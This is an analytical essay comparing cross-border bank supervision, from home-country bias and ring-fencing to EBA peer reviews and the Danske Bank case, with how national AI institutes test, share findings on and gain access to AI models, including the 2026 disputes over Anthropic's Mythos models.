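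As predicted, each additional percentage point of foreign ownership was associated with a price about 0.8% to 1% lower, and each additional point of foreign deposits or assets with a price about 0.8% to 1.3% higher, after controlling for factors such as the bank's size and whether Lehman Brothers had already failed. The pattern also held when 40 banks that had needed no intervention were added to check whether the choice of banks had produced it.

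This is decent evidence, but the sample is only 55 banks, and the pattern is not statistically significant before the adjustments. It also weakens when the price is taken two weeks or more before the intervention. A bigger problem is that the study counts blanket capital injections as interventions. In October 2008 the American and French governments put capital into their largest banks almost simultaneously, whether strong or weak, so the low prices for BNP Paribas and Crédit Agricole are weak evidence of how patient a supervisor was. This may also explain the rather surprising finding that authorities stepped in earlier at large banks.

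The three big Icelandic banks fit the theory almost perfectly. They had many foreign depositors and borrowers, nearly all their shareholders were Icelandic, and their debt was among the most expensive to insure by the time the authorities acted. But Washington Mutual's debt was also among the most expensive to insure by the time the authorities acted, and foreign losses can't explain that delay because the savings bank did practically all its business in the United States.

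### Banking nationalism

The supervisors in the model leave foreigners out of their calculations. European governments often went further and wanted their own banks to beat foreign rivals. Véron (2024), in *Europe's banking union at ten*, calls this banking nationalism, the inclination of governments "to protect and promote national banking champions". It goes back to the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when many of Europe's banks were founded with government sponsorship as part of national or colonial projects. In return, the banks often lent to the state and to companies it favoured.

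Véron's best example is the takeover of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO in 2007. Royal Bank of Scotland, Fortis of Belgium and the Netherlands, and Santander of Spain bought it together and divided it up. Santander then resold one piece, the Italian bank Antonveneta, to Monte dei Paschi di Siena at a profit. The British, Belgian and Italian authorities scrutinised these deals far too little, partly, in Véron's view, because they liked to see a national bank expand. Royal Bank of Scotland and Fortis collapsed the following year, and Monte dei Paschi declined more slowly. According to Beck and colleagues, Fortis already had solvency problems when it joined the bid. The Belgian and Dutch supervisors then quarrelled over which should lead its supervision, and in the crisis their governments broke it up along national lines.

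National authorities also kept foreign buyers out. They could vet anyone who wanted to buy a bank to make sure the buyer was fit to own one, and Véron writes that they often used this power well beyond that purpose. The wish to keep banks in domestic hands also encouraged rescues. A government that made a failing bank's creditors take losses risked raising borrowing costs for all the country's banks, and foreign rivals with more generous governments could then buy them. American officials anticipated some of this in 1991, after their own savings and loan crisis, when they warned that European countries might compete for banks by supervising them less strictly.

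Véron advocated a banking union before the term existed, and his account is a history that doesn't test for home-country bias. Of the 13 countries in the euro area when the crisis began, he finds that all but Finland had a glaring, public supervisory failure that ended in a taxpayer-funded rescue. Such widespread failure suggests that the supervisors shared a bad incentive, but it could also come from a shared mistake, since the capital rules themselves were too weak. The ABN AMRO deals are stronger evidence of this bias, because authorities approved their own banks' expansion with little scrutiny, which they would hardly have done for a foreign bank.

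Governments also needed buyers for their debt. Ongena, Popov and Van Horen (2019), in *The Invisible Hand of the Government*, used monthly data on banks' bond holdings to test whether governments in financial trouble pressed domestic banks to buy their bonds during the euro crisis. In months when a government had to replace an unusually large amount of maturing debt, domestic banks were considerably more likely than foreign banks to buy more of its bonds. This comparison helps isolate government pressure because the repayment dates were mostly fixed long before, and a bond that was a bargain for a domestic bank should have been a bargain for a foreign one as well. Small banks, weak banks and banks that had received government support responded most.

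Ongena and colleagues did not observe anyone applying pressure, and some banks surely bought the bonds for the high interest. But politicians were fairly open about what they expected. Véron recounts that when the ECB offered banks cheap long-term loans in late 2011, the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, remarked that "each state can turn to its banks".

The bonds made the banks more fragile. In mid-2023, home-country debt still made up 71% of the median large euro area bank's holdings of euro area government debt. At the median Spanish bank, domestic government debt was more than twice the bank's core capital, so a default that halved the debt's value would have wiped out that capital. A supervisor would not let a bank lend that much to a single company, but EU rules largely exempt government debt from the usual limits. A national supervisor that objected anyway would have made it harder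 for its own government to borrow.

### Ring-fencing

A host supervisor has the opposite temptation. HypoVereinsbank's depositors and borrowers are mostly German, but its profits go to UniCredit in Milan. In the model of Beck and colleagues, the host supervisor tends to be too strict when a bank's shareholders are foreign but its depositors and borrowers are domestic.

Home-country bias often takes the form of ring-fencing, which requires a foreign bank's subsidiary to keep its capital and liquidity (cash and assets it can sell quickly) inside the host country. Suppose UniCredit's parent company runs short of cash while its German subsidiary has €3 billion to spare. The Italian side wants to move the money to Milan. If the transfer would save the parent, a German refusal could bring down a group that had enough cash overall. But if the parent is going to fail anyway, the transfer just moves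 €3 billion of losses from Italy to Germany. The German supervisor is responsible for the German depositors and may not know which case it faces.

Ring-fencing alone therefore does not prove bias. *Cross-border banking, intragroup exposures and risk-taking*, by Cuijpers and Vlahu, gives another good reason for it. In their model, looser limits on transfers within a group can lead the parent to take more risk at home, because it can draw on its foreign subsidiaries. The danger is greatest when the subsidiaries are large and well capitalised. A better sign of bias would be a host demanding more capital from a foreign-owned bank than from a domestic bank with the same risks, or refusing a transfer even when the parent was plainly sound.

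Hosts can also be too lenient. Maier and Goetz (2021), in *Supervisory coordination without centralized capital regulation*, assume that when one subsidiary fails, its healthy sister abroad pays its debts to protect the group's reputation. A supervisor that ignores what this costs the other country has less reason to close a weak subsidiary early. So whether a host is too strict or too lenient seems to depend on whether it expects money to leave or enter the country in a crisis. Maier and Goetz also find that correcting the bias in one place can worsen it in another, because national governments respond to stricter central supervision by lowering capital requirements. Both countries can end up worse off.

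Central supervision did not end ring-fencing in the euro area. Bruegel's *European banking supervision* (2016) judged the ECB's early work broadly fair to the large banks, but found that the ECB still imposed capital and liquidity requirements on each national subsidiary as well as on the group. In *Unlocking the Banking Union* (2026), Beau, first deputy governor of the Banque de France, complained that supervisors still had to think about a bank's nationality and that cross-border groups were in practice "largely" collections of national entities. At the end of 2024, direct cross-border lending within the euro area made up less than 15% of bank lending to non-bank customers. Beau wants supervisors to let capital and liquidity move more freely within groups. He may well be right, though France is home to several of the largest groups and would receive many of those transfers. Host countries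 have less to gain as long as each still guarantees its own depositors.

### American developers and harm abroad

The United States has some of the incentives that Iceland had. Most of the jobs, tax revenue and strategic advantage from an American AI model stay at home, while its users and the people it could be used to harm live all over the world. The American economy is about a quarter of the world's. If the harm from a misused model were spread in the same proportion, 25% of it would fall on the United States, below the 50% at which the decision changed in the bank example. With that example's other numbers unchanged, a government that counted only domestic harm would not act until the chance of disaster passed 80%.

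The true share could be much higher, because American companies and agencies are attractive targets for hackers. Withholding an AI model also hurts foreign customers, which pushes the decision the other way. The theoretical model does suggest that a home government will prefer measures that mainly burden foreigners, and the June 2026 order to cut foreign nationals off from two Anthropic models fits that. But outsiders can't check how much weight the US government gives to harm abroad while its framework for testing AI models remains secret.

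The American center has a written duty to resist foreign rules on American technology, which amounts to an instruction to protect national firms. The center's publications provide some evidence of whether this duty affects its technical work.

### What CAISI publishes about whom

Since September 2025 the center, called CAISI for most of that time, has published at least six assessments of Chinese models. They cover two of Moonshot AI's Kimi models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and several DeepSeek models, including V4 Pro. NIST, the center's parent agency, lists no comparable series of reports on American models. It does list a test of an unreleased American model, which the American and British institutes carried out together in late 2024, and a notice about working with American developers.

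Some of this difference is justified. The developers of most of these Chinese models have published the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download and run them, and CAISI can test the models and write about them without permission. But it sees unreleased American models under voluntary agreements, and a developer that expected every weakness to appear on a government website might stop sharing its models. Open weights are also a security concern because nobody can recall them after a dangerous flaw is found.

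But if openness is the reason, it should apply to American open-weight models too, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss. Publishing full reports on those models, with the same tests and prominence, would be good evidence that CAISI chooses which models to evaluate by risk rather than nationality. NIST's list includes no such reports. This is only a weak reason for suspicion, because the center is small and the strongest open models are Chinese.

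The report on Kimi K3 is the most useful one for judging the work itself, because CAISI wrote it with Britain's AI Security Institute. They published it on 23 July 2026, a week after the model came out and a few days before Moonshot AI planned to release the weights. In one test, the model had to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The best models reached it in an average of 20 cases. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

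The two institutes ran the American models with their safeguards switched off. This was the fair way to compare ability, though it may look like favouritism, because Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, and a model that refused to try would have looked incapable. A customer may read the results as a recommendation of the American models, but they also imply that those models are the more dangerous ones for cyberattacks if their safeguards fail.

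The report is less balanced on safeguards. It states that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent the attacks and that the public versions of the American models have theirs switched on, but it doesn't report how well the American safeguards work. Readers could easily assume that they work well. Running the same requests against the public version of each model would show whether they do, and CAISI could publish the results without explaining how to get around the safeguards.

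CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro can be checked against an estimate from the developer, which has the opposite interest. In April 2026, CAISI estimated that the model was about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. DeepSeek's technical paper put the gap at roughly three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. CAISI's higher figure is consistent with bias, but DeepSeek had its own reasons to prefer a small gap, and the two may have used different tests or compared the model with different rivals. Since even DeepSeek admits to being months behind, most of the gap is probably real. CAISI also called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had assessed, which a strongly biased evaluator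 might have left out.

An evaluator can also be accurate on every question and still favour its own side through the questions it asks. In its assessment of Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier model in the same series, CAISI tested for political censorship and found the model "highly censored in Chinese", as NIST reports. I see no reason to doubt this, since Chinese law requires

 developers to keep their models within official political limits. But censorship has little to do with whether a model can help someone break into a network, and it is a subject on which Chinese models were bound to do badly. A neutral evaluator would put politically awkward questions about several countries, including the United States, to every model.

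Britain's institute would be a natural check on the American one, but a joint report like the one on Kimi K3 cannot show whether the two would have disagreed. Only testing models separately could show that, preferably American models as well as Chinese ones. The British institute is not entirely neutral either, since it depends on American developers for early access to their models, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

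The European Commission is a host authority with real powers over mostly foreign firms, so the banking model predicts that it will be too strict. It sent its first formal questions about safety incidents to OpenAI and Anthropic, both American. Those were the companies whose models had broken into other organisations' systems, so the questions are not evidence of bias. A fairer test would be whether the Commission sends the same questions to Mistral, the leading French developer, if a Mistral model does something similar.

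## Information sharing between supervisors

Before 2014, the German authorities could tell whether the Bank of Italy was too lenient with UniCredit only if they knew roughly what the Bank of Italy knew. Suppose Italian inspectors were reviewing UniCredit's loans to property developers. The Bank of Italy could have given Germany access to the firm by bringing a German examiner along, or sent raw evidence in the form of copies of the loan files. It could also have told the German authorities its conclusion, such as that UniCredit had set aside too little for bad loans, or published that conclusion for depositors and investors.

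Supervisors can share information by passing on their conclusions, handing over loan files, giving access to the bank or publishing. These differ in value, and an agreement may secure one without the others. A conclusion may take only a page, but the recipient has to trust whoever wrote it. With the loan files, the recipient can check the conclusion, provided nobody has left out unfavourable files. With access to the bank, it can request any file it wants. Publication reaches everyone, but bank supervisors use it sparingly because a public warning could start a run.

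AI institutes can share information about an AI model as bank supervisors do about a bank, exchanging test questions and transcripts instead of loan files.

### Memoranda and colleges

Bank supervisors usually set out how they will cooperate in a memorandum of understanding. *Regulatory Cooperation on Cross-Border Banking* (Beck 2016) explains that a memorandum can cover applications to open a branch or subsidiary in the other country, major changes in the bank's finances or management, and cooperation in a crisis. It is not legally binding, and a supervisor that ignores it faces no penalty. A supervisor can use it to promise capital ratios every quarter, but can hardly promise to pass on an examiner's hunch that a bank's managers are hiding something, even though the hunch may be more useful.

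Beck's sharpest criticism is that a memorandum becomes less useful as the bank's shares lose value. While the bank is healthy, neither supervisor risks much by being frank. Once it is failing, the home supervisor may worry that a frank report will prompt the host to ring-fence the bank's local assets and so hasten its failure. In 2008, European authorities agreed on a memorandum for financial crises, and several of their largest cross-border banks failed the same year. A 2010 review of those failures, published by the Bank for International Settlements, concluded that coordination had proved "challenging" without binding agreements or aligned incentives.

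A supervisory college is a standing group of supervisors for one bank. The home supervisor and the main host supervisors typically meet once or twice a year to compare assessments and plan their work. Under the international guidelines, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Supervisory colleges* (2026), the home supervisor designs the college and chooses its members. Colleges generally make no decisions, and each member keeps its own powers and duties. Members of large colleges may share less information, according to the guidelines. Some colleges therefore have a core of a few supervisors who see the most information and a wider group that sees less.

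This can leave out the countries with the most to lose. A subsidiary might hold a third of all deposits in a small country but make up only 1% of the group, so the home supervisor has little need to hear from that country. The Basel Committee now encourages home supervisors to consider how much a bank matters locally and to tell a host that asks why it was left out, but home supervisors still make the decision.

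The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) describes a 2023 study by Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner, who found that banks were more stable where their supervisors cooperated more. These banks were more stable because their assets were less risky, not because they held more capital. This makes sense because a supervisor can check a foreign subsidiary's capital ratio from a distance but cannot easily judge its loans. The pattern held only for the smaller cross-border banks. The largest may be too complex for cooperation to make much difference, or too big for anyone to let them fail.

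Better-run supervisory colleges might not solve this. The World Bank paper *Cross border banking supervision* (D'Hulster, 2011) argues that good practice is not enough while home and host supervisors have conflicting incentives. In *Fighting financial protectionism*, Schoenmaker expects voluntary cooperation to break down in a crisis, when governments have the most money at stake.

The Network of AI institutes works on evaluation methods and has no standing group for OpenAI or Anthropic, so it is not a college in the banking sense. If the institutes set up a college for each developer, as in banking, the American center would choose the members of most colleges. Kenya belongs to the Network, and its firms may come to depend heavily on an American model. But Kenya would bring the developer little revenue, so the center would have no particular reason to invite it.

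### Why supervisors report coarsely

Even a supervisor that answers every question may distort its answers. *Cooperation in international banking supervision* (Holthausen and Rønde, 2004) models a multinational bank whose supervisors each care only about their own country. The supervisors communicate through cheap talk, which economists define as messages that cost nothing to send and that the recipient cannot check.

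A simple example shows what goes wrong. A host supervisor knows the health *h* of a bank's local branch on a scale from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. The home supervisor does not know *h*, but it decides whether to close the bank. Closure is worth 40 − *h* to the home country, so the home supervisor wants to close the bank if *h* is below 40. The host has more local depositors to protect. Closure is worth 60 − *h* to the host country, so the host supervisor wants to close the bank if *h* is below 60. For the two countries together, closure is worth

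(40 − *h*) + (60 − *h*) = 100 − 2*h*,

so the right decision is to close the bank if *h* is below 50.

If the home supervisor believed every number it received, the host would report 30 whenever the true figure was between 40 and 60. The home supervisor can work this out, so it stops believing exact numbers. But it can still believe a report with only two grades, "weak" for anything below 60 and "sound" for anything above. The average weak branch has a health of 30, which is below 40, so the home supervisor closes the bank when the host reports "weak". The host has no reason to lie, because each grade leads to the decision it wants. However, the bank also closes when *h* is 55, although the two countries together would be better off keeping it open.

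Now suppose the host wants closure whenever *h* is below 90. Weak branches then have an average health of 45, which is above 40, so the home supervisor ignores the report. Because the average health of all branches is 50, the home supervisor always keeps the bank open, even when *h* is 5 and both supervisors would want to close it.

Holthausen and Rønde prove more generally that supervisors cannot reach the best closure decisions unless their interests coincide perfectly, and that the decisions improve as their interests converge. The bank can also exploit the disagreement by choosing in which country to invest. In the 2005 version of the paper, they add that a supranational supervisor with no information of its own can sometimes do better, especially when national interests are far apart. In the example, a central supervisor would know no more than the home supervisor, but it could use a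 report that the home supervisor had to ignore. If it gave both countries equal weight, it would want to close the bank when the branch's health was below 65, halfway between 40 and 90. When it heard "weak", it would estimate the branch's health at 45 and close the bank. It would still close some banks that it should have kept open, but the two countries would do better on average than if the bank never closed.

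Supervisors deal with one another for years, and one that exaggerates today may not be believed next time. This encourages honesty, though probably least when a large bank is about to fail and much depends on a single decision. Supervisors can also check one another's claims, for example when a home supervisor visits a foreign branch or reads its loan files.

Among the AI institutes, information mostly has to go the other way, from home to host. The American center is likely to see a new American model first, but other governments have to decide whether to warn their hospitals and power companies about it. Because the center has a duty to resist foreign rules on American technology, host governments have reason to discount a reassuring report from it, even an accurate one, unless they can test the model or at least read the transcripts.

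### Landsbanki's warning signs

Landsbanki's host supervisor in Britain saw the danger months ahead but could do little about it. At the Icelandic government's request, Jännäri (2009), a former head of Finland's financial supervisor, reviewed what had happened. Landsbanki launched its Icesave accounts in Britain in October 2006, and they grew quickly. In February 2008 the British supervisor began detailed talks with the bank about whether it could meet withdrawals. The talks continued in Iceland in March.

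The result was a plan to move the accounts from Landsbanki's London branch to a British subsidiary, where Britain would have supervised them. The subsidiary would have needed assets to match the deposits. Landsbanki could not transfer those assets quickly because of limits on large exposures and conditions in its borrowing contracts, and it ran out of time.

Iceland's authorities had also been warned. In late February 2008, a British consultant invited by the central bank described how the country's banks and economy might collapse. His conclusions reached the supervisor and several ministries in March. In May, Landsbanki opened Icesave in the Netherlands. By September, it held €1.7 billion of deposits there and £4.8 billion in Britain.

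Better information might have helped the Dutch supervisor warn savers, but European rules gave it little power to keep out a branch of a bank with an Icelandic licence. The foreign authorities also needed to know whether Iceland could and would support its banks. Iceland's supervisor repeatedly asked the ministries about this during 2008 but never got a clear plan, so no memorandum between supervisors could have given the foreign authorities the answer.

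### From no regular reports to 152

The European Court of Auditors' *EU efforts to fight money laundering in the banking sector are fragmented* (2021) includes a rare count of what supervisors send one another. The ECB supervises the soundness of large banks, but legislators left the fight against money laundering to national authorities. The two jobs overlap, because a bank that depends on criminals' money may fail once prosecutors start investigating. After scandals such as the one at Denmark's Danske Bank, EU legislators made it easier for the two sides to cooperate, and an agreement between the ECB and about 50 authorities took effect in January 2019.

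| What passed between them | January to November 2019 | December 2019 to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Regular reports from the authorities to the ECB | 0 | 152, on 110 banks |
| Reports the authorities sent on their own initiative | 55, on 32 banks | 17, on 13 banks |
| Authorities' replies to ECB requests | 18, to 19 requests | 1, to 3 requests |
| Regular reports from the ECB to the authorities | 75, on 65 banks | 79, on 69 banks |

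For the first eleven months, the authorities sent the ECB no regular reports on any large bank. They sent information when they thought it was important or when the ECB asked for it. But for about a third of the banks, neither side sent the other any information under the agreement.

The ECB had set up a six-person contact point at the end of 2018, so that national authorities would know whom to write to. It also wrote standard templates for requests and reports. The reports became part of the ECB's annual review of each bank, so authorities no longer had to decide each time whether a matter deserved a letter. This routine was probably the most important change, since the contact point existed throughout the eleven months without regular reports. The improvement may also be smaller than it looks, because if the first annual batch was due around December, the months before it would look empty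 however willing the authorities were to share information.

The longest delays the auditors described, of up to six months, were in information the ECB sent out. ECB managers had very little authority to release anything themselves, so each item went through several layers of approval, and the agreement set no clear deadlines. Some of the late information concerned suspicious sales of bad loans, which a national authority might have wanted to act on at once.

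The reports from the national authorities also varied in quality. Some authorities sent the ECB full inspection reports, but others sent only summaries, so for some banks the ECB had conclusions without the evidence behind them. The authorities also rated banks on different scales. Still, in a sample of 12 banks, the auditors found that the ECB had taken the information it received into account in its decisions.

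AI institutes could copy the contact point, the templates and the routine without new legal powers, although they would need developers' consent to pass on confidential material. A common template would be especially useful because the institutes do not yet share a scale for their results, but each institute could still report only on models it has had access to.

### The access disputes of 2026

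In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company at first gave it only to a small group of mostly American organisations, so they could repair their software before others could attack it. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model and, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, published an evaluation that month. Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

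*Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman as saying that by mid-May the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic and still had no access to Mythos. Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, confirmed to the European Parliament that the talks had not produced access (LaCasse, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). She also said that her Office's analysis of Mythos had found significant capabilities. The Office presumably relied on conclusions others had published, because it could not access the model itself.

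In June, US export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 led Anthropic to suspend both models for everyone. Washington lifted the controls on Fable 5 in July. According to an earlier ITPro article, linked in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, the dispute ended with Anthropic tightening its safeguards and offering the US government wider early access to its models.

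Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September. The Financial Times reported that the company had let comparable American organisations test the model but not the British institute, and that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Anthropic did not explain why. A Cabinet Office spokesperson did not deny the report and pointed out that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week. The same month, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, finally began testing Mythos 5 but did not get version 5.1 either. The AI Office's new enforcement powers had taken effect a month earlier, and the Commission had said in May that it would use them to obtain Mythos if needed.

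On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share the new models with the British institute until American authorities had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, quotes a senior US official as saying that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". That policy does not necessarily conflict with the British test of GPT-6 Astra, since American agencies may have finished testing that model first. But the request came at a bad time for the British institute. Once a model is on sale, the institute can test the public version, as anyone can, but any flaws it finds will already have reached the public.

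The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the US administration had reversed its request. Neither the White House nor the companies immediately answered questions from Reuters (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026), but the British government announced on 12 October that its institute was testing the latest models, which supports the report. The usual figure of 17 days without access is the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's. The interruption was probably closer to six weeks for Anthropic's models, because the company had left the institute out of the Mythos 5.1 launch on 1 September.

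Official statements are the source for the Commission's lack of access in May, the export controls and the return of British testing in October. The evidence for the September events is thinner. It comes from the Financial Times and Politico, which are reliable newspapers, and the British government did not contradict them. But Anthropic has not said why it withheld Mythos 5.1, and the White House has not published its request or the terms on which it withdrew it. Outsiders cannot tell whether the White House could repeat the request for the next model.

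### Reasons to withhold a model

Some reasons for withholding a model are good. Every additional tester could leak what a model can do or how to get around its safeguards. Harry Law, a researcher at Cambridge, suggested to Schaefer that Anthropic wanted the best outside testers with the least risk of leaks and the least bureaucracy. He thought the British institute had a proven record, while the AI Office had yet to prove itself. This plausibly explains what happened in May, but not why the British institute lost access in September, when its record was even longer.

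National advantage fits what happened in September better. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, according to TNW. A government that thinks this way may want to know what a model can do before even a close ally does. It may also see foreign institutes' tests as an attempt to govern American technology. But withholding models has a drawback for the United States too. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, pointed out that the British institute has more capacity overall than the American center, so Washington was keeping new models from the stronger tester.

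Commercial motives are harder to document. Outside testing can delay a launch, and a regulator could use what it learns against the company. A developer also has good reason not to annoy the government that can stop its exports. But competition can also encourage sharing. In May, while Anthropic was keeping Mythos from EU bodies, OpenAI offered the Commission its new cyber model, which was useful to European defenders and good publicity for OpenAI.

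People often cite European regulation as the reason American companies hold back their products. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the research organisation GovAI, examined 375 language model releases from June 2018 to May 2026 and found that companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in Britain. GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases it counted mainly to regulation, especially data protection law. These figures cover products on sale, so they reveal little about why a government tester might not see an unreleased model. GovAI also found that no company had delayed a public release in either market in the first five months of 2026, and suggested that American security concerns may now be the greater barrier.

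### What the institutes publish

An institute that cannot test a model can still learn from what another institute publishes, so the American center's publications have attracted attention. Reports that the government restricted them in June 2026 remain unconfirmed. The center did not stop publishing entirely, since it released its joint report on Kimi K3 in July and another item on a Chinese model in August. The government could have restricted only findings about American models, but the center published few of those before June, so its list of publications would look much the same with or without such a restriction.

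The Canadian AI Safety Institute has argued that openness should be the norm. The AI Security Institute summarises its 2026 paper, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, as a case for maximum transparency with "selective disclosure". Evaluators should state clearly what a test was for and how they ran it, so that others can trust the result and compare it with their own. They should hold back details that could help someone cause harm, such as test questions about biological weapons or the methods that defeated a model's safeguards. Some questions should also stay secret for a scientific reason, which is that a later model trained on them, even by accident, may score well because it has memorised the answers.

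This publication rule is sensible and addresses a question on which the Network's members had failed to agree earlier in the year. Its weakness is that each institute must judge for itself what is too dangerous to publish. An institute that wanted to protect a national champion, or its own access, could withhold an embarrassing result and call it sensitive. Readers could not check this, because the missing details are often the ones they would need to repeat the test, but another institute could if it received the withheld material in confidence. Sharing it this way would preserve most of the security benefit and make the published conclusion more credible.

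### Britain and Canada

On 13 October 2026, Britain and Canada renewed a May 2024 agreement between their AI institutes. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) provides for regular exchanges on what the most advanced models can do, on new risks and on evaluation methods. The two countries will also explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, and work together on security standards. They can share sensitive reports through "appropriate Five Eyes channels", the secure links of the intelligence alliance that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand.

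The two governments have reason to be frank with each other because both are mainly hosts to American models and neither gains much by misleading the other about them. The problem that Holthausen and Rønde describe should therefore be mild. Secure channels also let the two governments share evidence too dangerous to publish. But six of the Network's ten members, including the EU and Japan, are outside the Five Eyes and would not see what passes through those channels.

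The announcement does not give either institute a right to test a model, and no agreement between two host countries could guarantee that an American developer will cooperate. If the British institute alone had access, Canada might at least learn what it had found. The timing is less clear, because the announcement sets no deadline for sharing findings. The ECB's delays of up to six months arose under an agreement that also lacked clear deadlines.

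## Peer review among supervisors

Most reports that the Bank of Italy sent to Germany before 2014 would have been about UniCredit. However many they received, the German authorities wouldn't have learned whether the Bank of Italy had enough examiners, how quickly it followed up a bad inspection, or whether it was stricter with foreign banks than with Italian ones. Somebody has to examine the supervisor itself to find that out, and in a peer review other supervisors do it. French and Austrian officials might, for example, read a sample of the Bank of Italy's inspection files and judge whether it acted on its inspectors' findings.

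Joint testing compares results but does not examine supervisors' conduct. In 2013 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, had 32 large banks estimate the risk of the same hypothetical loans. The estimates differed so much that a bank with a capital ratio of 10% could have reported anything from 8% to 12%, depending on whose estimates it used. This finding was useful, but it did not show whether a particular supervisor had been careless in approving a bank's model.

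An audit examines conduct, but the auditors come from outside the profession. The European Court of Auditors doesn't supervise banks, and the ECB doesn't audit it in return. Peer reviewers normally avoid legal verdicts, such as a finding that an authority broke EU law. They can call a supervisor's work poor without claiming that it was illegal.

Peers know the job, so they can tell a thin inspection file from a good one. But they also need one another's help, and this year's reviewer may be under review next year.

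### How an EBA peer review runs

The European Banking Authority (EBA) is an EU agency that writes detailed banking standards and checks how national authorities apply them. Unlike the ECB, it covers the whole EU and doesn't supervise banks. The voting members of its Board of Supervisors are the heads of the national authorities, with one vote each, so the authorities that the EBA reviews also largely run it.

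Each peer review covers one subject, which the EBA normally announces in a public two-year plan. The list on the EBA's website, *Peer Reviews*, includes reviews of how authorities deal with bad loans, banks' computer risks, deposit guarantee schemes and the licensing of payment firms. Under the EBA's *Decision on Establishing a Framework for Ad-Hoc Peer Review Committees* (2020), an EBA employee chairs the review team. The other members come from the EBA's staff and national authorities after an open call for volunteers, and nobody may review their own authority.

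The EBA's *Decision on the Adoption of a Peer Review Methodology* (2020) sets out the steps of a review. The review team first writes down what it expects of a supervisory authority and turns this into a questionnaire of mostly yes-or-no questions. The authorities assess themselves and attach evidence, such as internal procedures. The team then challenges their answers, and it has to judge what each authority does in practice as well as what its rulebook requires. It reviews all the authorities at the same time to grade them consistently.

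There are four main grades. Suppose the review team expects an authority to do a yearly check of every bank's plan for reducing its bad loans. An authority that does so gets "fully applied". One that misses a few small, healthy banks gets "largely applied", because it has left no serious risk unaddressed. One that misses several weak banks gets "partially applied", and one that never checks gets "not applied". Mondo Visione, a financial news service, reports that most grades were good in a 2025 review of how six authorities check the gender diversity of banks' management, but three authorities got "partially applied" on one of the six benchmarks.

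The authorities can comment on the draft before it goes to the Board of Supervisors for adoption. A team member who disagrees with a finding about their own country may attach an explanation but can't block the report. The EBA then publishes the main findings, although the board may leave out passages that could endanger financial stability. Two years later, a team with as many of the same members as possible reports on what the authorities have done since. The EBA can issue recommendations, but it can't force an authority to follow them.

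The EBA's 2023 peer review of payment firm licensing probably improved the process, although a firm's waiting time still depended heavily on where it applied. In its December 2025 follow-up, the EBA found that most supervisors had given applicants clearer guidance and simplified their own procedures, but that delays remained. A licence took four to six months in the fastest countries and 27 months in one other, according to A&O Shearman's *EBA follow-up peer review report on authorisation under PSD2* (2025).

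### What changed in 2020

Much of this procedure dates from a reform that took effect in January 2020. Until then, a standing Review Panel ran the peer reviews, and the EBA could publish criticism of an authority only with that authority's consent. Under the reform, each review has a new team chaired by a member of the EBA's staff, and the EBA must publish the main findings and carry out the two-year follow-up. The EU's securities regulator, which went through the same reform, said the aims were more independence and more weight for recommendations, in wired-gov's *ESMA Announces New Methodology For Peer Reviews* (2020).

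The reform also made it harder for the board to suppress a report. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1093/2010* (2010), as amended, gives board members eight working days to vote in writing, and the report passes unless a majority of them objects. If three members object to deciding in writing, however, the board discusses the report and takes an ordinary majority vote. If the published findings differ from the team's, the EBA must send the team's version confidentially to the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission. A board that weakens a finding can therefore expect difficult questions from these institutions, though not from the public.

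The EBA has carried out more peer reviews since. Its website lists six from 2013 to 2019 and eleven from 2021 to 2025, plus four follow-ups, all from 2024 or 2025. But the national authorities still hold the votes on the board, and in 2019 they showed how they use them when a fellow authority is in serious trouble.

### The Danske Bank vote

Between 2007 and 2015, about €200 billion of suspicious payments passed through the Estonian branch of Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank. The Danish authority, as the home supervisor, was responsible for the bank as a whole, including how its managers controlled the branch. The Estonian authority was responsible for checking that the branch followed anti-money-laundering rules.

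In September 2018 the European Commission asked the EBA to investigate whether the two authorities had broken EU law. Fellow supervisors would decide the case, so it is a good test of how they judge one another when much is at stake. It was not a peer review in the EBA's sense, because the outcome would be a legal finding.

The EBA's staff prepared the case for a panel made up of the EBA's chair and six board members from countries not involved. The panel found four breaches of EU law between 2007 and 2014, under two banking directives and one on money laundering, and proposed a recommendation setting them out. European CEO, citing the Financial Times, reports that the 45-page draft faulted both authorities for a lack of due diligence and poor monitoring of the bank's governance, and proposed reforms. The Board of Supervisors rejected the recommendation on 16 April 2019.

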